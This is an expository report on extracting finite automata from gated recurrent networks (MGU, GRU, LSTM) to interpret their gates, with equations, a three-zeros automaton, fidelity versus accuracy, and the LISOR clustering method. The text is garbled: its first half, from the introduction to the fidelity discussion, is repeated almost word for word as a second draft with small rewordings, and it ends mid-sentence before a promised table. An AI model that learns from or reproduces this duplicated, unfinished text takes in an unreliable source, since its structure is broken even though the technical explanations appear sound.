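# Explaining the gates of recurrent networks with extracted finite automata

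## Recurrent networks, gates and finite automata

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers have used these networks for translation, speech recognition and modelling physical systems. *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit Neural Networks* (De Carli, Previtali and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), as widely adopted in control engineering.

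Both kinds contain gates, which are vectors of values between 0 and 1 that are recomputed at each step and multiply part of the network's memory or input. Training sets the weights behind the gates, so nobody chooses what a gate responds to, and the raw values explain little. An LSTM layer with 100 hidden units produces 300 gate values for every symbol it reads. One way to find out what those values do is to extract a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and labelled arrows between them, from the trained network and use it to work out the gates' role. C. Lee Giles and others began extracting automata from networks without gates in the early 1990s. An automaton is attractive, according to Hou and Zhou (2018) in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, because a person can step through it by hand and predict the answer, which nobody can do with the network's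 matrix products.

### How a recurrent network reads a sequence

Any recurrent network consists of two functions:

$$h_t = \phi(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = \psi(h_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is a vector that encodes the $t$-th symbol, $h_t$ is the hidden state after that symbol, and $y_t$ is the output. The function $\phi$ is the same at every step. To read the string 1001, the network starts from an initial state $h_0$ (usually all zeros) and applies $\phi$ four times. If the task is to accept or reject strings, $\psi$ computes the decision from the last hidden state. That state has to contain everything the network retains about the string. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) calls it a summary of the whole input.

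Gates were introduced to address the vanishing gradient problem in training. Gradient descent relies on calculating how a change in an early state $h_k$ would alter the error at a later step $t$. The chain rule gives that influence as a product of $t-k$ matrices of partial derivatives, one per step. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that if the norm of every such matrix stays below some $\eta < 1$, the influence shrinks at least as fast as $\eta^{t-k}$. With $\eta = 0.9$, less than one per cent of it remains after fifty steps, so the network has almost no signal from which to learn that a symbol fifty steps back mattered. The product can also explode, which is a separate problem. Gated cells reduce the vanishing because they add new content to the old instead of replacing it. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical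 Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, explain that this addition creates a shortcut through time along which the error can travel back with little loss.

### Four cells, from no gate to three

Hou and Zhou work with four cells that have zero, one, two and three gates. The equations below use the notation of *Minimal Gated Unit for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2016). The square bracket $[a, b]$ stacks two vectors, $\odot$ multiplies them component by component, and $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each $W$ is a weight matrix and each $b$ is a bias vector, both learned in training.

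The simple recurrent network (SRN) has no gate and computes its whole state anew at each step:

$$h_t = \tanh(W[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b).$$

The minimal gated unit (MGU) has one gate, $f_t$. It first computes a candidate $\tilde h_t$ and then blends the candidate with the old state:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_f)$$
$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W_h[f_t \odot h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_h)$$
$$h_t = (1 - f_t) \odot h_{t-1} + f_t \odot \tilde h_t.$$

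The GRU splits that gate's work between an update gate $z_t$ and a reset gate $r_t$:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_z), \qquad r_t = \sigma(W_r[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_r)$$
$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W_h[r_t \odot h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_h)$$
$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t.$$

The LSTM keeps a further memory vector, the cell state $c_t$, and has a forget gate $f_t$, an input gate $i_t$ and an output gate $o_t$:

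$$f_t = \sigma(W_f[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_f), \quad i_t = \sigma(W_i[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_i), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_o[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_o)$$
$$\tilde c_t = \tanh(W_c[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_c)$$
$$c_t = c_{t-1} \odot f_t + \tilde c_t \odot i_t, \qquad h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t.$$

| Cell | Gate | What it multiplies | Effect near 0 | Effect near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGU | forget $f$ | the candidate, and the old state inside the candidate; $1-f$ multiplies the old state in the blend | keeps the old value | overwrites with the candidate |
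| GRU | update $z$ | the candidate; $1-z$ multiplies the old state in the blend | keeps the old value | overwrites with the candidate |
| GRU | reset $r$ | the old state inside the candidate | candidate ignores the old value | candidate uses the old value in full |
| LSTM | forget $f$ | the old cell state | erases it | keeps it |
| LSTM | input $i$ | the candidate | adds nothing | adds the candidate in full |
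| LSTM | output $o$ | the squashed cell state | hides the cell from the rest of the network | exposes it |

A gate whose values lie close to 0 or 1 is saturated, and it then works as a switch.

These equations give the cells different abilities. In the MGU and the GRU, each new value is a weighted average of an old value and a candidate, so a state that starts between −1 and 1 stays in that range. De Carli and colleagues prove this for the MGU. The LSTM's forget and input gates are independent, so both can be near 1 at once, and the cell state then grows by up to 1 per step, like a counter. Because the MGU uses one gate for both updating and resetting, a unit that holds its value ($f$ near 0) contributes nothing to any candidate at that step, although it still feeds into the gate. A GRU unit can hold its value and contribute to other units' candidates at the same time.

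Papers differ on whether an update gate of 1 keeps the old state or overwrites it. Cho and colleagues, who introduced the GRU, multiplied the old state by $z_t$ and the candidate by $1 - z_t$, so 1 means keep. In the equation that Chung and colleagues published the same year, with three of the same authors, 1 means overwrite, as it does above. Zhou and colleagues note that the two forms are mathematically equivalent, since $\sigma(-a) = 1 - \sigma(a)$ and reversing the sign of the gate's weights and bias therefore turns one into the other. But a plot of gate values has the opposite meaning under the other convention. Chung and colleagues themselves write that the error passes back easily when the gate is near 1, which is true of the LSTM's forget gate but false of the update gate in their own equation. The name "forget gate" is also ambiguous, because a value of 1 keeps the old state in the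 LSTM and overwrites it in the MGU.

The number of gates also depends on how a gate is defined. De Carli and colleagues include the candidate because it too has weights and a nonlinear function, so they count two gates in the MGU and three in the GRU. Under the narrower definition used here, a gate must be a multiplier between 0 and 1, so the MGU has one gate and the GRU has two. Under either definition, the SRN has one weight matrix, the MGU two, the GRU three and the LSTM four.

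### Finite automata

A deterministic finite automaton has five parts: a finite alphabet $\Sigma$, a finite set of states $Q$, a start state, a set $F$ of accepting states, and a transition function $\delta$ that gives exactly one next state for each pair of state and symbol. The automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the last symbol, and otherwise rejects it. The set of strings it accepts is its language, and the languages that finite automata can recognise are the regular languages.

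Finite automata and recurrent networks are similar enough that one definition can cover both. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, defines a sequential machine as a set of states with an initial state, a transition function and an output function. Such a machine is a deterministic finite automaton if its set of states is finite and its output is yes or no, and it can be a recurrent network if its states are vectors of real numbers.

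Take binary strings that never contain three zeros in a row. This is the fourth of the Tomita grammars, seven small languages that researchers commonly use to test extraction, as listed by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*. Hou and Zhou use it too, under the name "000". Four states suffice:

| State | What has happened so far | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
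|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ (start) | nothing read yet, or the last symbol was 1 | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | yes |
| $q_1$ | the string ends in exactly one 0 | $q_2$ | $q_0$ | yes |
| $q_2$ | the string ends in exactly two 0s | $q_3$ | $q_0$ | yes |
| $q_3$ | three 0s in a row have occurred | $q_3$ | $q_3$ | no |

In the rows for $q_0$, $q_1$ and $q_2$, no run of three zeros has occurred yet. On 1001 the automaton goes $q_0 \to q_0 \to q_1 \to q_2 \to q_0$ and accepts. On 10001 it goes $q_0 \to q_0 \to q_1 \to q_2 \to q_3 \to q_3$ and rejects. The final 1 does not change the result, because no arrow leads from $q_3$ to another state.

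No automaton with fewer states recognises this language. Two strings are equivalent if every continuation leads to the same verdict for both. A continuation of 0 separates $q_2$ from $q_0$ and $q_1$, because a third consecutive zero causes rejection. A continuation of 00 separates $q_1$ from $q_0$ in the same way. The empty continuation separates $q_3$ from the rest, since $q_3$ already rejects. There are therefore four classes of strings, and an automaton that put two of them in one state would give the wrong verdict for some continuation. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, every regular language has a minimal automaton, unique up to the names of its states, with exactly one state per class.

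A trained network has no such short list of states. It may produce a slightly different hidden vector for each string that ends in two zeros, and all those vectors would correspond to $q_2$. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) starts from the most literal automaton, which has a state for every hidden vector that some input string produces and arrows that follow the network's updates. Researchers usually have to merge vectors to get a small machine, most often by clustering nearby ones.

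Extracting an automaton from an LSTM also requires choosing which vector to use as the state. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) chose ungated networks for extraction, partly because they held that the next hidden state in LSTMs and GRUs does not depend on the current one alone. The equations support this only for the LSTM, and only if the state excludes the cell state. A GRU's next state follows from $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$, and an LSTM's from $h_{t-1}$, $c_{t-1}$ and $x_t$. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) counts both vectors, so a two-layer LSTM with 100 units per layer has a state of 400 numbers. Ginn and colleagues' other reason, that the complicated dynamics of gated cells make extraction harder in practice, does not depend on this point.

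### Two ways to read gates off an automaton

People who say that an extracted automaton reveals something about gates may mean either of two things.

Explaining gates with extracted automata may mean comparing kinds of cell. A researcher trains an SRN, an MGU, a GRU and an LSTM on the same language, extracts an automaton from each, and compares the automata, for instance by how many states each needs to classify strings well. Hou and Zhou did this and found that MGUs gave the smallest automata. Such a result is about the design of cells and doesn't show what a particular gate did at a particular step. Each extra gate also adds its own weight matrix, so the comparison varies the number of weights along with the number of gates.

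An explanation of the gates may instead mean that, inside one trained network, a gate's values match particular arrows of the automaton. Suppose that one unit of a GRU records whether three zeros have occurred. Its update gate should be near 1 on the arrow from $q_2$ to $q_3$, where the unit has to take a new value. If the gate protects the record from later symbols, it should be near 0 on both arrows from $q_3$ back to itself. A researcher can check this by running strings through the network and noting the gate's value each time the automaton takes one of those arrows. The check isn't conclusive, because a gate near 1 in $q_3$ still preserves the record if the candidate happens to equal the stored value.

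A small extracted automaton does not imply that the network's gates switch cleanly, nor the reverse. An MGU could yield a four-state automaton while its gate stayed near 0.5 throughout, and an LSTM whose gates switched cleanly on every transition could still yield a large automaton.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Both readings assume that the automaton describes the network it came from. Fidelity measures this as the share of inputs on which the automaton and the network give the same answer, right or wrong. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the correct answer. Wang and colleagues define both as counts over a set of test strings.

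A network might learn the three-zeros language slightly wrong and reject a string only after four zeros in a row. We can compare this network with three automata on five strings. Automaton A is the four-state machine above, B has an extra state and rejects only after a fourth zero in a row, and C is like A but also rejects strings without any zero.

| String | Correct answer | Network | A | B | C |
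|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 0100 | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 10001 | reject | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| 0000 | reject | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 1111 | accept | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| Accuracy | | 4/5 | 5/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Fidelity | | | 4/5 | 5/5 | 3/5 |

A is the best account of the language, and B is the best account of the network. B and C are equally accurate, yet C is a much worse description of the network because its mistake falls on a different string. With only two possible answers, the automaton and the network disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other right, so

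$$1 - \text{fidelity} = e_{\text{net}} + e_{\text{aut}} - 2\,e_{\text{both}},$$

where the three terms on the right are the network's error rate, the automaton's error rate and the share of strings on which both err. If the network makes no mistakes on the test strings, fidelity and accuracy are the same number.

Hou and Zhou discuss a dilemma that Zhou raised in 2004: if the extracted rules can be more accurate than the network, then insisting on fidelity reduces accuracy. They argue that this doesn't apply to their own automata, because extraction discards the network's rarer transitions and an automaton that has lost information can't be more accurate than the network it came from. I don't think losing information rules out higher accuracy.

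## Recurrent networks, gates and finite automata

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers have used such networks for translation, speech recognition and modelling physical systems. They are still in use, and *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit Neural Networks* (De Carli, Previtali and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), as widely adopted in control engineering.

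A gate in a recurrent network is a vector of values between 0 and 1, computed at each step, that multiplies part of the network's memory or input. Training sets the weights that determine these values, so nobody chooses what a gate responds to, and the raw numbers explain little. An LSTM layer with 100 hidden units produces 300 gate values for every symbol it reads. One way to find out what the gates do is to build a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and labelled arrows between them, from the trained network and infer the gates' role from it. C. Lee Giles and others began building automata from networks without gates in the early 1990s. The attraction of an automaton, according to Hou and Zhou (2018) in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, is that a person can step through it by hand and predict the answer, which nobody can do with the network's matrix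 products.

### How a recurrent network reads a sequence

Any recurrent network consists of two functions:

$$h_t = \phi(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = \psi(h_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is a vector that encodes the $t$-th symbol, $h_t$ is the hidden state after that symbol, and $y_t$ is the output. The function $\phi$ is the same at every step. To read the string 1001, the network starts from an initial state $h_0$ (usually all zeros) and applies $\phi$ four times. If the task is to accept or reject strings, $\psi$ computes the decision from the last hidden state. That state must contain everything the network retains about the string. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) call it a summary of the whole input in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*.

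Gates were a response to the vanishing gradient problem in training. Gradient descent depends on how a change in an early state $h_k$ would alter the error at a later step $t$, and the chain rule gives that influence as a product of $t-k$ matrices of partial derivatives, one per step. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) shows that if the norm of every such matrix stays below some $\eta < 1$, the influence shrinks at least as fast as $\eta^{t-k}$. With $\eta = 0.9$, less than one per cent of it remains after fifty steps, so the network has almost no signal from which to learn that a symbol fifty steps back mattered. The product can also explode, which is a separate problem. Gated cells ease the vanishing gradient problem because they add new content to the old instead of replacing it. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural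 Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) explains that this addition creates a shortcut through time along which the error can travel back with little loss.

### Four cells, from no gate to three

Hou and Zhou work with four cells that have zero, one, two and three gates. The equations below use the notation of *Minimal Gated Unit for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2016). In them, $[a, b]$ stacks two vectors, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component, and $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weight matrices $W$ and bias vectors $b$.

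The simple recurrent network (SRN) has no gate and computes its whole state anew at each step:

$$h_t = \tanh(W[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b).$$

The minimal gated unit (MGU) has one gate, $f_t$. It first computes a candidate $\tilde h_t$ and then blends the candidate with the old state:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_f)$$
$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W_h[f_t \odot h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_h)$$
$$h_t = (1 - f_t) \odot h_{t-1} + f_t \odot \tilde h_t.$$

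The GRU splits that gate's work between an update gate $z_t$ and a reset gate $r_t$:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_z), \qquad r_t = \sigma(W_r[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_r)$$
$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W_h[r_t \odot h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_h)$$
$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t.$$

The LSTM keeps a further memory vector, the cell state $c_t$, and has a forget gate $f_t$, an input gate $i_t$ and an output gate $o_t$:

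$$f_t = \sigma(W_f[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_f), \quad i_t = \sigma(W_i[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_i), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_o[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_o)$$
$$\tilde c_t = \tanh(W_c[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_c)$$
$$c_t = c_{t-1} \odot f_t + \tilde c_t \odot i_t, \qquad h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t.$$

| Cell | Gate | What it multiplies | Effect near 0 | Effect near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGU | forget $f$ | the candidate, and the old state inside the candidate; $1-f$ multiplies the old state in the blend | keeps the old value | overwrites with the candidate |
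| GRU | update $z$ | the candidate; $1-z$ multiplies the old state in the blend | keeps the old value | overwrites with the candidate |
| GRU | reset $r$ | the old state inside the candidate | candidate ignores the old value | candidate uses the old value in full |
| LSTM | forget $f$ | the old cell state | erases it | keeps it |
| LSTM | input $i$ | the candidate | adds nothing | adds the candidate in full |
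| LSTM | output $o$ | the squashed cell state | hides the cell from the rest of the network | exposes it |

A gate whose values lie close to 0 or 1 is saturated, and it then works as a switch.

In the MGU and the GRU, each new value is a weighted average of an old value and a candidate, so a state that starts between −1 and 1 stays in that range; De Carli and colleagues prove this for the MGU. The LSTM's forget and input gates are independent, so both can be near 1 at once, and the cell state can then grow by up to 1 per step, like a counter. The MGU uses the same gate to update the state and to filter the old state that enters the candidate. A unit that holds its value ($f$ near 0) therefore contributes almost nothing to any candidate at that step, although it still feeds into the gate. A GRU unit can hold its value and still contribute to the candidates of other units.

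Papers define the GRU's update gate in two opposite ways. Cho and colleagues, who introduced the GRU, multiplied the old state by $z_t$ and the candidate by $1 - z_t$, so a gate value of 1 keeps the old state. In the equation that Chung and colleagues published the same year, a value of 1 overwrites the old state, as it does earlier in this report. Zhou and colleagues note that the two forms are mathematically equivalent. Since $\sigma(-a) = 1 - \sigma(a)$, reversing the sign of the gate's weights and bias turns one into the other. But the same plot of gate values has opposite meanings under the two conventions. Chung and colleagues themselves write that the error passes back easily when the gate is near 1, which is true of the LSTM's forget gate but false of the update gate in their own equation. The name "forget gate" is also ambiguous, since a value of 1 keeps the old state in the LSTM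 but overwrites it in the MGU.

The number of gates also depends on how a gate is defined. De Carli and colleagues count the candidate as a gate because it too has weights and a nonlinear function, so the MGU has two gates and the GRU three. If a gate has to be a multiplier between 0 and 1, the MGU has one and the GRU two. Under either definition, the SRN has one weight matrix, the MGU two, the GRU three and the LSTM four.

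### Finite automata

A deterministic finite automaton has five parts: a finite alphabet $\Sigma$, a finite set of states $Q$, a start state, a set $F$ of accepting states, and a transition function $\delta$ that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. The automaton accepts a string if the last symbol leaves it in an accepting state, and otherwise rejects it. The set of strings it accepts is its language, and the languages that finite automata can recognise are the regular languages.

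Finite automata and recurrent networks are similar enough that one definition can cover both. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, defines a sequential machine as a set of states with an initial state, a transition function and an output function. Such a machine is a deterministic finite automaton if its set of states is finite and its output is yes or no, and it can be a recurrent network if its states are vectors of real numbers.

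Take binary strings that never contain three zeros in a row. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, list this language as the fourth of the Tomita grammars, seven small languages on which researchers commonly test extraction. Hou and Zhou use it too, under the name "000". Four states suffice:

| State | What has happened so far | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
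|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ (start) | nothing read yet, or the last symbol was 1 | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | yes |
| $q_1$ | the string ends in exactly one 0 | $q_2$ | $q_0$ | yes |
| $q_2$ | the string ends in exactly two 0s | $q_3$ | $q_0$ | yes |
| $q_3$ | three 0s in a row have occurred | $q_3$ | $q_3$ | no |

In the rows for $q_0$, $q_1$ and $q_2$, no run of three zeros has occurred yet. On 1001 the automaton goes $q_0 \to q_0 \to q_1 \to q_2 \to q_0$ and accepts. On 10001 it goes $q_0 \to q_0 \to q_1 \to q_2 \to q_3 \to q_3$ and rejects. The final 1 doesn't change the state, because no arrow leads from $q_3$ to another state.

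No automaton with fewer states recognises this language. Two strings are equivalent if every continuation leads to the same verdict for both. The continuation 0 separates $q_2$ from $q_0$ and $q_1$, because it causes rejection after two zeros but not after fewer. The continuation 00 separates $q_1$ from $q_0$ in the same way, and the empty continuation separates $q_3$ from the rest, since $q_3$ already rejects. The strings therefore fall into four classes, and an automaton that put two classes in one state would give the wrong verdict for some continuation. More generally, the Myhill–Nerode theorem states that every regular language has a minimal automaton, unique up to the names of its states, with exactly one state per class.

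A trained network has no such short list of states. It may produce a slightly different hidden vector for each string that ends in two zeros, and all of those vectors would correspond to $q_2$. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) starts from the most literal construction, in which every hidden vector that some input string produces is a state and the arrows follow the network's updates. Researchers usually have to merge vectors to get a small machine, most often by clustering nearby ones.

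An LSTM has both a hidden state and a cell state, so extraction also requires deciding which vector to use. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) chose ungated networks for extraction partly because, they argue, the next hidden state in LSTMs and GRUs does not depend on the current one alone. The equations support this only for the LSTM, and only if the cell state is left out. A GRU computes its next state from $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$, and an LSTM uses $h_{t-1}$, $c_{t-1}$ and $x_t$. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) accordingly counts both vectors, so a two-layer LSTM with 100 units per layer has a state of 400 numbers. Ginn and colleagues' other reason, that the complicated dynamics of gated cells make extraction harder in practice, does not depend on this point.

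### Two ways to read gates off an automaton

People who say that an extracted automaton reveals something about gates may mean a comparison between kinds of cell. A researcher trains an SRN, an MGU, a GRU and an LSTM on the same language, extracts an automaton from each, and compares, for instance, how many states each automaton needs to classify strings well. Hou and Zhou did this and found that MGUs gave the smallest automata. Such a result concerns the design of cells and does not show what any particular gate did at any particular step. The comparison also varies the number of weights along with the number of gates, because each extra gate has its own weight matrix.

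Or they may mean that, within one trained network, a gate's values match particular arrows of the automaton. Suppose that one unit of a GRU records whether three zeros have occurred. Its update gate should be near 1 on the arrow from $q_2$ to $q_3$, where the unit has to take a new value. The gate should be near 0 on the two arrows that loop from $q_3$ back to itself, if it is what protects the record from later symbols. A researcher can check this by running strings through the network and noting the gate's value each time the automaton takes one of those arrows. The check isn't conclusive, because a gate near 1 in $q_3$ still preserves the record if the candidate equals the stored value.

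A small extracted automaton and cleanly switching gates can each occur without the other. An MGU could yield a four-state automaton while its gate stayed near 0.5 throughout, and an LSTM could yield a large automaton even if its gates switched cleanly on every transition.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Both readings assume that the automaton describes the network it came from. Fidelity measures this as the share of inputs on which the automaton gives the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is correct. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the correct answer. Wang and colleagues define both as counts over a set of test strings.

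A network might learn the three-zeros language slightly wrong and reject a string only after four zeros in a row. We can compare this network with three automata on five strings. Automaton A is the four-state machine above, B has an extra state and rejects only after a fourth zero in a row, and C is like A but also rejects strings without any zero.

| String | Correct answer | Network | A | B | C |
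|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 0100 | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 10001 | reject | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| 0000 | reject | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 1111 | accept | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| Accuracy | | 4/5 | 5/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Fidelity | | | 4/5 | 5/5 | 3/5 |

A is the best account of the language, and B is the best account of the network. B and C are equally accurate, yet C is a much worse description of the network because its mistake falls on a different string. With only two possible answers, the automaton and the network disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other right, so

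$$1 - \text{fidelity} = e_{\text{net}} + e_{\text{aut}} - 2\,e_{\text{both}},$$

where the three terms on the right are the network's error rate, the automaton's error rate and the share of strings on which both err. If the network makes no mistakes on the test strings, fidelity and accuracy are the same number.

Hou and Zhou discuss a dilemma that Zhou raised in 2004. If extracted rules can be more accurate than the network, then insisting on fidelity lowers accuracy. They dismiss the dilemma for their own automata, arguing that extraction discards the network's rarer transitions and that an automaton that has lost information cannot be more accurate than the network it came from. This does not follow, because the network may err on those rare transitions, in which case dropping them would raise accuracy and lower fidelity.

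A network's accuracy can differ from the fidelity of the automaton extracted from it. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), a network trained on the sixth Tomita grammar (the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of three) is 99.89 per cent accurate, while the extracted automaton has a fidelity of 100 per cent. If both figures come from the same strings, the automaton makes the same mistakes as the network.

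Either score can also miss errors on strings outside the test set. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* reports a network with 100 per cent accuracy on its training and test sets that accepted the word "acall", which is not in the target language. The extraction procedure found the word while searching for disagreements between the network and the automaton. In the same paper, a 118-state automaton agreed with its network on the whole training set and on more than 99.9 per cent of sampled strings, but after 400 seconds the procedure had not established that the two were equivalent.

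## How to extract an automaton from a gated network

Hou and Zhou call their extraction procedure LISOR, for "Learning with Interpretable Structure frOm gated Rnn". It groups the network's hidden vectors into clusters, treats each cluster as a state, and determines the transitions between states by counting how often the network moves from one cluster to another. Omlin and Giles did something similar with ungated networks in 1996, but cut each dimension of the hidden state into equal intervals. Even with two intervals per dimension, a network with 50 hidden units has $2^{50}$ possible states, so that approach does not scale to current networks.

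### Recording the hidden states

LISOR needs a trained network and a set of strings to run through it. Hou and Zhou trained networks with three layers of 10 units on two artificial tasks. The first was to pick out 0110 from the 16 binary strings of length four. The second was to recognize the three-zeros language, with strings of 5 to 20 symbols. They ran a validation set through each network and recorded the hidden state after every symbol. The 16 strings of the 0110 task gave 64 vectors, and the 500 validation strings of the three-zeros task would give roughly 6,000 vectors.

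A state that none of these strings reaches cannot appear in the automaton, and a symbol that never occurs in them gets no arrows. This matters for their third task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, because its alphabet consists of thousands of English words. Hou and Zhou therefore used the 200 test reviews for the recording. They measured the automata's accuracy on the same reviews, so the scores are weak evidence about how the automata would handle new ones.

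The choice of vector to record also matters. The recorded vectors have 10 dimensions, although each network has 30 hidden values and the LSTM has another 30 in its cell states, so they are the $h$ of a single layer. This is presumably the top layer, since a later step of LISOR passes cluster centres to the classifier. This keeps the clustering simple, and the classifier takes exactly this vector as input. But the top layer's next state also depends on the layers below. Two strings can produce the same $h$ in the top layer but different states in the lower layers, and the next symbol can then send them to different clusters.

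Leaving out the cell state causes the same trouble in an LSTM, and here a gate is responsible. Suppose one unit has $c = 2$ after one string and $c = -2$ after another, with an output gate of 0.01 both times. The hidden values are then $0.01\tanh(\pm 2)$, about 0.01 and −0.01, and any clustering method will put them in the same cluster. If the output gate opens at the next step while the cell keeps its value, the hidden values jump to about 0.96 and −0.96, so the automaton would need two arrows from the same state for the same symbol.

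Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, avoid this by joining $h$ and $c$ into one vector. The joint vector has twice as many dimensions as $h$ alone, and cell values that grow with the length of the string can dominate the distance between two vectors.

### Clustering them

The basic version, LISOR-k, uses k-means++. K-means places $k$ centres to minimise the average squared distance from each vector to its nearest centre, and k-means++ chooses the starting centres more carefully. This step relies on the clustering hypothesis, which holds that the vectors form groups that correspond to automaton states. Kolen had objected early on that any such division of the state space loses information. Hou and Zhou supported the hypothesis with two-dimensional plots of 400 vectors per network, and Muškardin and colleagues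 later tested it on 1,350 networks.

A second version, LISOR-x, adds features for a vector's position in its string. If there are $n$ strings, each vector gets $n$ extra entries, all zero except that the $j$-th vector of string $i$ has the value $j$ in place $i$. The idea is that vectors close in time should also be close in space. The squared distance between vectors at positions $j$ and $j'$ becomes

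$$\lVert h - h' \rVert^2 + (j-j')^2 \ \text{ in the same string}, \qquad \lVert h - h' \rVert^2 + j^2 + j'^2 \ \text{ in different strings}.$$

With 10 units between −1 and 1, the first term cannot exceed 40. Two vectors at position 10 of different strings get an extra 200, even if their hidden states are identical. This is strange because an automaton state is supposed to group different strings that have the same future. LISOR-x needed more clusters than LISOR-k for two of the four cells on the 0110 task, but fewer for three of the four on the three-zeros task.

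The most important choice is the number of clusters, $k$. If $k$ equals the number of recorded vectors, the automaton only stores the recorded strings. If $k$ is too small, clusters mix strings that the automaton should treat differently. Hou and Zhou tried values from 2 to 64 on the 0110 task and from 2 to 200 on the three-zeros task. They chose the smallest $k$ at which the automaton reached a target accuracy of 100 per cent for 0110 and 70 per cent for three zeros. Some other clustering methods, such as DBSCAN and mean shift, need a radius or bandwidth instead of $k$.

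It makes sense to allow more clusters than the minimal automaton has states, because a network can form several clusters for one state. Muškardin and colleagues set the weights of some networks by hand so that each implemented a known automaton, and these networks formed a cluster for every pair of state and symbol. By that count, the four-state automaton for three zeros would have eight clusters. The extra clusters do no harm if a standard minimisation algorithm is then used to merge equivalent states, since merging them doesn't change the verdict on any string. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, did this in a k-means baseline for ungated networks. With $k = 20$, the baseline recovered the minimal automaton for six of the seven Tomita grammars, but did little better than chance on the seventh. LISOR has no minimisation step, so its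 automata can have more states than their languages require.

### Start state and accepting states

LISOR adds a start state $S$ that contains no vectors, on the grounds that the network has no previous hidden state when it reads the first symbol. An automaton built from $k$ clusters then has $k+1$ states. For the three-zeros language, $S$ is redundant because the correct start state is the same as the state after a 1. The automaton could instead start in the cluster that contains $h_0$, the network's initial hidden state. The baseline of Merrill and Tsilivis feeds the network a special start symbol and starts the automaton in the cluster that contains the resulting hidden state.

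LISOR decides which clusters accept by passing each cluster's centre to the network's classifier. This is quick, but the centre may be a vector that no string produces. If the classifier computes a weighted sum and accepts when it is positive, the centre's score is the average of its members' scores. Three vectors with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.5 average −0.1, so LISOR would mark their cluster as rejecting although the network accepts two of the three. Merrill and Tsilivis instead take a majority vote among the members. Either rule mislabels many vectors when a cluster contains many of both kinds.

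### Counting transitions

For each symbol $s$, LISOR fills a matrix $N_s$ in which the entry $N_s(i,j)$ is the number of times the network moved from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$ on reading $s$. An automaton can have only one arrow per state and symbol, so LISOR keeps the most frequent move:

$$\delta(i, s) = \arg\max_j N_s(i,j).$$

Suppose that a network recognises the three-zeros language perfectly and that we record it on all 16 strings of length four. We choose $k = 3$, one too few. Cluster A holds the vectors after a 1, as long as three zeros have not yet occurred. Cluster B holds the vectors after one zero and after two zeros, mixed together. Cluster D holds the vectors after three zeros in a row have occurred. The counts for the symbol 0 are then:

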